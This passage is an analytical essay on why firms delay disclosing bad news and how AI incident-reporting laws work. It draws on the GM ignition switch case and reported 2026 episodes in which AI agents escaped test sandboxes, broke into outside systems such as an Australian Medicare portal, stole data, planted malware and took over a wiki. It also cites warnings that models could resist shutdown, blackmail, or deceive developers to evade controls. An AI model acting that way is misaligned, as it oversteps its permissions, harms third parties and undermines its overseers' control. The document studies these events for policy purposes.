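Developers that score below about 41 therefore stay silent, and buyers value every silent developer at about 41. A developer that scores 5 gains about 36 by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it apart from developers that never ran a test. About 29% of the silent developers are hiding a result.

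If only one developer in ten had no results, the threshold would fall to 24. A regulator can therefore make silence less profitable by requiring every developer to run a standard test, even if publishing the score remains optional.

Firms may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose every developer has a result, but publishing it costs 10. A developer at the threshold score t gets t − 10 by publishing and t/2, the average hidden score, by staying silent. These are equal when t is 20, so scores below 20 stay hidden. If publishing costs 25, scores below 50 stay hidden.

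Disclosing bad news can expose a firm to lawsuits. If Larkfield publishes the four alarming runs and its model later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can use the report to show that Larkfield knew of the danger. A full account of the runs might also reveal trade secrets, helping rivals copy the model and hackers misuse it. Larkfield could avoid much of this risk by publishing a summary and giving a regulator the details in confidence. If it says that even a summary would reveal secrets, a director should ask to see the sentences that a rival could use.

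A firm can also avoid having bad news to disclose by not looking for it. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will force a halt costing $100 million. The test has an expected cost of $30 million, plus the cost of computing. If she skips it, she can truthfully say the company has no evidence of danger. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to publish results can discourage firms from testing. A regulator that requires publication should therefore require the test as well.

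Unravelling also depends on buyers caring about what the firm is hiding. Larkfield's customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but they have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a break-in at somebody else's hospital. Larkfield may therefore lose few sales by staying silent, even if its customers suspect the worst.

The chance of exposure matters too. Suppose Larkfield would lose 20 by announcing the four runs and 60 if it were caught hiding them. It will stay silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. An outsider can better predict what a firm will do by finding out who else knows. A secret shared by a contractor, a victim and 50 employees is much harder to keep than one known only to a tester and her manager.

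### Evidence that managers delay bad news

In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki used share prices to test whether managers delay bad news. If managers leak good news early and hold bad news back, share prices should rise before a company formally announces good news, while bad news should surprise investors when it is announced. They compared the market's reaction to dividend increases and cuts, and to managers' good and bad profit forecasts. Prices moved more on the bad news, and Kothari and his colleagues concluded that managers, on average, delay it.

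The evidence is indirect. Companies are very reluctant to cut dividends and may do so only when they are in serious trouble, in which case a cut is bigger news than an increase. The study also concerns financial news, which companies usually have to report in their accounts eventually. An AI company has no such deadline for disclosing a worrying test result, so the delay could be longer.

Fear of lawsuits can make managers disclose bad news sooner. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner found that companies sometimes warn of poor profits before their results are due, and argued that they do so partly to limit shareholder lawsuits. This pressure helps investors more than other people, because shareholders who overpaid for their shares can show what they lost by not knowing, while someone who lived with a hidden risk and escaped harm cannot.

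### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002, General Motors engineer Raymond DeGiorgio approved an ignition switch for the company's small cars even though the key turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

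By 2005, GM had received reports of cars stalling on the road. Engineers considered an improvement that would have cost about 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for tooling, but the company rejected it as too expensive for what it would achieve. GM classed the stalls as a customer convenience issue rather than a safety issue, and told dealers to advise owners to take heavy items off their key rings.

DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 but left the part number unchanged. GM's investigators later saw that newer cars had fewer airbag failures, but found no change in their records that would explain it. In 2007, a Wisconsin police officer who examined a fatal crash linked the switch to the airbags, a connection GM's own investigators took years to make. In 2013, an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, took the old and new switches apart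 and found the difference.

In February 2014, GM began recalling cars over a faulty ignition switch, and it eventually recalled about 2.6 million. Federal prosecutors concluded that some of its staff had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that the company had concealed this from the regulator and the public for about 20 months. The law required carmakers to report a safety defect within five working days.

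GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. Its compensation fund, which required less proof than a court would, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. GM paid about $595 million through the fund, $900 million to settle the criminal case, a $35 million civil penalty and $575 million to settle lawsuits by shareholders and crash victims. These payments total about $2.1 billion. Based on the 2005 estimate, better switches for 2.6 million cars would have cost less than $3 million.

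Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, found that one committee after another had discussed the fault without anyone taking responsibility for it. He found no evidence that the most senior executives had known of the defect before the end of 2013. His account favors the executives who commissioned it, but it is consistent with the records of the early years, when the engineers investigating the crashes did not understand that a stall would switch off the airbags.

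GM's concealment after 2012 was therefore the last part of a longer failure. The company had also trained employees to use mild words in documents, such as "issue" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect". An executive who sends Larkfield's board a note about a "containment issue, resolved" is softening the news in the same way, which is another reason for the board to insist on the tester's own report.

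### Ways to keep risk information from outsiders

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), draw on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to describe four ways AI firms may keep outsiders from learning about risks. A firm can influence information generation by deciding what research happens and how. It can limit visibility by letting fewer people inside or outside the company see the results. It can affect credibility by shaping how others interpret the evidence and how far they trust it. It can withhold acknowledgement by avoiding or limiting its recognition of a risk.

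GM's history shows at least two ways a firm can fail to disclose bad news. The unchanged part number hid a repair, whatever DeGiorgio intended by it, and the label "customer convenience" kept the company from acknowledging a danger. A firm that skips a test uses the first method.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI gave the evaluators METR and Redwood Research six days inside the company after the Hugging Face incident, and that critics thought METR had too little time and access. Six days may have been enough to produce a useful report, but the limit was set by OpenAI, the company under investigation.

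Ezell and Bucknall also list seven kinds of remedy, several of which address the reasons for silence in the economic models. Compulsory experiments would reduce the number of firms that can plausibly say they have no results. Changes to liability and immunity rules, or wider legal privilege (the right to keep certain documents out of court), could reduce the legal risk of being candid. The others are better scientific oversight, risk assessments by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, and protection for people who report risks. Privilege could easily backfire if companies used it to hide ordinary test results, so a legislature might grant it only for documents a firm has already given to the regulator.

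### How long AI companies took in 2026

The disclosure lag is the time between when a firm learns of an incident and when it tells those affected, the authorities or the public. The lag is easiest to measure for the incident in Australia, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an inbox for security tip-offs from the public.

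Staff at Services Australia saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

OpenAI took at least 29 days to disclose the break-in after noticing it. The figure most often quoted, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, is the 84 days from the break-in to the email. That includes up to 55 days when OpenAI seems not to have noticed the break-in, which is a failure of monitoring rather than of disclosure. Services Australia took another five days after the email to close the portal, so the flaw stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew of it.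 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, but someone else could have found the same flaw in that time.

Google's incident happened during a test that an outside firm, Irregular, ran in May. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* explains that Irregular had left the internet connection open by mistake and had named the fictional target after a real business. Gemini guessed a password in one run and used login details it found online in two others. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September.

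Google argued that it did not need to announce the break-ins, because Gemini did no damage and stopped when it detected its mistake. The company likened the break-ins to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look for flaws.

Until then, Google had been one of the few AI developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Its silence looked like a clean record, which is the ambiguity Dye described.

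Anthropic searched its records and found three break-ins by its models. The model stole data in one and planted malware in another, according to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, and the earliest happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had prompted the search, so Anthropic told the public at most about nine days after starting it.

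Meta's incident was also linked to one of Irregular's tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told every affected developer in late July. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack.

OpenAI's review of old runs turned up many more cases. On 25 September the company said it had notified dozens of organisations (MeriTalk, *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). Five days later it put the number at more than 100 (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls or affected the availability of its services, and says it errs on the side of notifying. A notice does not mean that the agents saw private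 information.

In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. Its officials knew, but the company decided not to disclose it, and the public learned of it only in September. OpenAI later explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The people responsible for the site might still have wanted to know.

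| Event | Firm learned | Victims or government told | Public told | Who revealed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | The Australian prime minister | Information Age; Asianet Newsable |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies, May | Late July, from Irregular | July by one account; otherwise unknown | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal | The Tribune; BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* |
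| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, from April | Late July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | Freedman and Hadfield; Anadolu Agency |
| Meta's Muse model broke into another company, date unknown | Probably late July, from Irregular | Unknown | 5 August | Meta | ETV Bharat |
| OpenAI's agents misused more than 100 organisations' sites or services, various dates | Mid-August for the Australian sites; otherwise unknown | On a rolling basis; more than 100 by 26 September | 25 and 30 September | OpenAI, and some of those affected | MeriTalk; Zahn |
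| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, spring | Unknown; reportedly months before it came out | Unknown | Early September | Independent researchers and Reuters | NDTV; Nolan |

Outsiders told the public first in three of the six cases. Nobody can calculate from the table how often AI companies hide incidents, because it leaves out those that stayed hidden. Too many dates are unknown to rank the companies fairly. Anthropic appears to have told the public fastest, but no report gives the date when it told the victims.

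Anthropic and Meta both went public soon after Irregular contacted the affected developers, when each could expect that the story might come out. That fits the idea that firms disclose when exposure seems likely. But Google received the same warning and kept quiet for about seven weeks, so a firm won't always disclose bad news just because others know about it.

Freedman and Hadfield argued in August that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. By the end of September, a newspaper, a group of researchers and a government had each revealed a case that the company involved had not announced. Outsiders can find some of these incidents, but usually only if a victim, a contractor or someone in the company leaves evidence.

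### Telling a legitimate delay from concealment

Security researchers have long accepted that some bad news should wait. If Larkfield's model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, publishing the flaw at once would help criminals exploit it. Researchers usually tell the software's owner immediately and the public later. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives the owner 90 days to repair a flaw.

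This practice can't justify OpenAI's delay in Australia, because only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not know the portal needed repair. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had shared preliminary findings in July, when it announced the Hugging Face incident and promised a technical report in the coming weeks (OpenAI, 2026), though Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion.

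OpenAI published a voluntary reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out that OpenAI has set no fixed timetable for complex cases. These include cases that may require it to notify a third party, which are the most likely to involve a victim.

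The first six reports under this policy did not mention the Medicare portal, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. The policy allows this omission because it puts such cases on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Even some of the simpler cases were old. One dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so the public heard of it about 11 months later.

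A better policy would set separate deadlines for telling the victim and telling the public. Larkfield could promise to contact the owner of any system its model has probably entered within three days, even if it can say only which system and when. It could then wait up to 90 days for the owner to repair the flaw before publishing. Warning a contact who can act is also better than writing to a public inbox that attracts hoaxes and that staff check once a day.

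Victims sometimes want secrecy too. On 18 September, the security chief at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. By then the portal was offline and staff were still checking what the agent had done. OpenAI is therefore not solely to blame for the 13 days between its email and Albanese's announcement.

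Finding old incidents also takes time. Zahn reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expects to find more cases. It can't notify the victim of an incident it hasn't found, but it can say when it started looking, how much it has searched and how many cases are waiting for a decision. Those figures would help outsiders tell whether OpenAI is slow to find incidents or slow to disclose them.

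Google's silence is harder to defend as a delay, because Google said that the incident didn't merit disclosure, not that it was waiting for a repair. But it had told the three companies and the federal authorities, so it withheld the news only from the public. GM withheld its news from the regulator and from people still driving the cars, which was far more dangerous.

### What investors learn from Anthropic's filing

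A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks to investors. If its registration statement contains a material falsehood, or leaves out a material fact that the law requires, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A prospectus is therefore more reliable than a blog post, although Anthropic notes on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy or adequacy.

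Risks take up about 30% of Anthropic's IPO filing, some 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models could resist shutdown, use blackmail to stay in operation, or get into other organisations' systems. It also says that a model helping to build its successor could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or correct.

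CBS News quotes Anthropic as saying that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, to cover. This is one of the company's most useful admissions because an investor or regulator can infer that victims might go unpaid, which a company would have little reason to volunteer in an advertisement.

A list of possible harms does little to help readers judge how likely those harms are. A developer whose models escape from one test in a million can write that its models "could" gain unauthorised access to other systems, and so can a developer whose models escape every week. If both print the same warning, buyers are no better able to tell which developer's models are safer than if neither had disclosed anything.

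These warnings are more useful when they include details. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, measured how many names, numbers, dates and places companies included in their risk factors, and reported that share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific ones. For an AI developer, useful details would include how many times its models left a test environment in the past year and how long the developer took to notice.

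A company's warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In March 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed, and The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Investors should therefore read Anthropic's warning about access to other organisations' systems alongside the break-ins that the company disclosed in 2026.

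Investor disclosure is also a poor guide to harm to other people. When Anthropic filed, CBS News put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. A break-in that cost hospitals $1 billion would be a disaster for them, but even if Anthropic had to pay for all of the damage, the bill would be less than 0.1% of that value. Its lawyers might reasonably conclude that shareholders didn't need to know. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He writes that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions that people may lose skills by relying on AI.

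Chakravorti proposes a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would explain who checks its AI and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it serves the people its conduct affects, but he says its disclosures describe effort rather than results. Anthropic could use those reports to list each incident involving an outside organisation, and when it learned of the incident, told the victim and told the public.

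## Requiring incident reports

A company that writes its own account of its incidents can leave out the worst ones. A reporting law forbids this, but only for events that fit the law's definition. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, but their definitions may exclude many of the incidents of 2026.

### The four laws compared

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's version, the RAISE Act (*Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, the Daily Herald reports.

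In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, adds specific deadlines. Developers can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

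The three American laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, based on the term "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

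| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training); death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property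 or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
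| Are reports public? | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No; confidentiality rules apply |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
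| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Source | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | European Commission; Future of Life Institute |

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on it.

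The time limits start at different moments, so they are less comparable than they look. Suppose Larkfield's tester finds the sandbox escape on a Monday and the company takes three weeks to investigate. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so Larkfield could argue that they began only when the investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which could be that Monday.

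The American penalties are tiny for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. Lawmakers had considered much larger American penalties. SB 53's maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

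Suppose Larkfield has $2 billion in annual revenue, and a report would cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost sales. California's maximum fine is less than that, so if Larkfield considered only the maximum fine, it would save money by breaking the law even if it was certain to be caught. The European maximum would be $60 million, so on the same basis Larkfield would report if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 8%. The American penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the laws set no fine for failing to do so.

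None of the four laws requires the developer to tell the victim. Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally apply to the organisation that held the data. If Larkfield's model broke into a hospital, the hospital might have to warn its patients, but only once it had found out about the break-in.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI checked whether the breach met the American definition. A compliance officer at OpenAI would have had to make the same check in July 2026, but only for California, because the other two state laws were not yet in force.

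She could quickly rule out the parts of the definition that require actual harm. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in financial damage. That leaves the clause on deception, which requires OpenAI to report only if every part of it is met.

The clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". OpenAI's agents left the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. This didn't necessarily involve deception, and the agents may just have used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena point out that public accounts don't show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The officer could search the logs for disguised traffic, deleted records or false progress reports. If she found any of these, the incident would probably meet this part of the clause.

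SB 53 doesn't define deception. The European Commission's Code defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that involves evading oversight. A California court wouldn't have to follow that definition, but it shows that legislators could have defined the term.

The model must also have used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The sandbox was clearly a control, so this condition depends mostly on whether the model used deception.

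The clause then excludes behaviour that an evaluation was "designed to elicit". OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack and had switched off the filters that normally block it, so its lawyers could argue that the test was meant to produce hacking. But "this behavior" in the clause refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

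The hardest phrase to apply is "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, which favours reporting. But the damage was limited, and Arnold and Llerena consider the breach a long way from an event that could kill or injure dozens of people. "Demonstrates" also seems to require more than a suspicion, and the law gives no baseline for "increased". The officer can't tell whether to compare the risk with the level OpenAI believed existed the day before or with the risk from other models.

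Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the breach. The clause creates a duty to report only if three uncertain conditions all hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. To use invented figures, if the officer put the chance of deception at 60%, of the evaluation condition at 80% and of the risk condition at 40%, and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would be 19%.

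She might still file a report to be safe, since it would be short and confidential. But California requires the report to include "the reasons the incident qualifies" as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have to write that its model had deceived it and had shown an increased risk of catastrophe. Few lawyers would advise a client to volunteer that when it's unclear whether the client has to report. A regulator could fix this by adding a box to the form for incidents that the company reports as a precaution.

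From January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws will make the officer's decision slightly easier, because a reasonable belief will be enough to trigger the duty to report. She will still need to believe that every part of the clause is true.

### The European answer

OpenAI signed the Code of Practice in 2025. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, the Code appears to have required it to tell the AI Office by 25 July. California's deadline, had it applied, would have been 4 August.

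It is also unclear whether the breach would count as a serious incident. Under the Code, the AI Act's definition of a term prevails where there is one. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which Standard Intelligence's *Incident reporting* summarises, doesn't mention cybersecurity, so the breach would have to fit one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. If the agents reached Europeans' personal data, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that no fundamental right was involved.

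The other doubt is whether the Act covers the model. The Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and the internal research model mainly responsible for the breach had not been released. Under the Code, developers should track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to report to the AI Office than to California, though it might have argued successfully that it didn't have to.

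A European report would also be much more useful. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the Code, a report should cover the victim, the chain of events, the model's outputs, the root cause and the company's response, and the final version is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Arnold and Llerena list questions that California's form would leave unanswered, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

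### Words that would have covered it

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a better definition of an incident. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it covered the escape of model weights, the unauthorised use of a model and the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". The incident also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so there would still have been some doubt about which incidents counted. But a sandbox that fails to contain a model is a failed control, and nobody would have had to decide whether the model was being deceptive.

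A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters, or tries to enter, a computer system that its developer has no permission to use. A company can usually establish this from its logs in a few days. The rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, as well as those by Google's and Anthropic's models. It would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent trying one wrong password, so the regulator could let companies report only a monthly count of these.

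New York could adopt such a rule without new legislation, because its new office may consider additional reporting requirements. California would probably have to amend SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year any updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to that of a critical safety incident.

Even without a critical safety incident, large developers in California have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This summary may be the regulator's best chance of learning about a case like Hugging Face, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessment, so the summary will contain little if the company's assessment was limited. Developers also face the $1 million penalty if they break their own published safety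 frameworks or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Whether disclosure changes what firms do

The most relevant evidence for a listed AI company comes from mining. After an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records. Those records were already on a government website, so the effect of publicity alone could be studied. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, reports the results.

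One study compared mines whose owners had to file incident reports with mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9%. Managers could have reduced the injury figures by recording fewer injuries, but government inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in citations makes a real improvement more likely.

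Congress could apply the same idea to AI by requiring listed developers to state in each quarterly report how many times their models had entered other organisations' systems. This would cost very little. The requirement would cover Anthropic but not OpenAI, at least until OpenAI goes public too. Serious AI incidents are also much rarer than mine citations, so investors would learn less from each quarter's figure.

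Publicity about one firm can also influence others. In 2009, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually about $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared employers with fines just above and just below the cutoff, who should be much alike apart from the press release. OSHA later found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres if the original case had led to a press release. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

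Regulators shouldn't expect an effect that large at AI companies, because local newspapers had rarely covered these employers before, whereas any break-in by an OpenAI model already makes headlines. Still, Johnson's study supports naming the company when a regulator finds a violation, since its rivals may change their practices in response. Anthropic similarly searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement.

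*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, found a smaller benefit from laws that make companies tell people when their data has been stolen. The study used consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 and the different dates on which American states passed these laws. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. Some of that reduction may have come from customers who froze their accounts after a warning, rather than from better security at companies. If so, that is another argument for telling victims, which the AI laws don't require.

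Publishing figures can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) found that doctors and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health then suffered. An AI developer can similarly improve its published figures by monitoring its models less. OpenAI raised its own incident count by searching its old records, and a developer that never searched would have a much lower count. Regulators who publish incident counts should therefore also publish how many runs each company monitored.

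### What aviation learned about near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

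The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees a danger writes to NASA. Its analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database.

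Reporting also gives a pilot limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a strong personal reason to report it.

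NASA has received more than two million reports since its aviation safety reporting system began in 1976. Flying has become much safer in that time, but it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed, because engines, radar and training also improved and no comparable country went without such a system. The number of reports also can't show how common a danger is, because NASA doesn't know how many people encountered it and didn't report it.

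There is better evidence that protection produces more reports. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* that Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Nearly all of the increase must have been events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, because mistakes can't have become 65 times more common in that time.

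Unlike pilots, frontier AI developers are so few that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Anyone reading an anonymous report about agents that broke into a large host of AI models would know whose agents they were. A pilot also risks dying in an accident if the cause of a near miss isn't fixed, while a developer's managers usually don't. Confidentiality and immunity may therefore get AI companies to report incidents without making them much more careful.

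### Confidential or public

All four laws keep individual reports confidential. Confidentiality helps a company report quickly, before it knows how serious the problem is, and keeps criminals from learning about unrepaired flaws. California can still pass a report to its Legislature, its governor or the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

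Keeping incident reports secret permanently would forfeit the benefits that Christensen and Johnson measured and prevent outsiders from studying the incidents. Arnold and Llerena argue that outside experts' public discussion of the Hugging Face breach was invaluable. A legislature could instead require the company to report confidentially within 72 hours and the regulator to publish a summary naming the company after 90 days, or once the flaw is repaired. The regulator would also need a final deadline for publishing, because otherwise a company could keep its report secret by never finishing the repair.

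Which agency receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies of safety-critical industries to examine how governments should divide such responsibilities. The FAA's experience suggests that people confess more readily to an agency that can't punish them. California's Office of Emergency Services is a little like NASA in that it can't seek a penalty, which only the attorney general can do. But the office can forward reports to the attorney general, and SB 53 doesn't forbid their use as evidence. Illinois sends every report to its attorney general from the start.

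### Serious harm only, or near misses too

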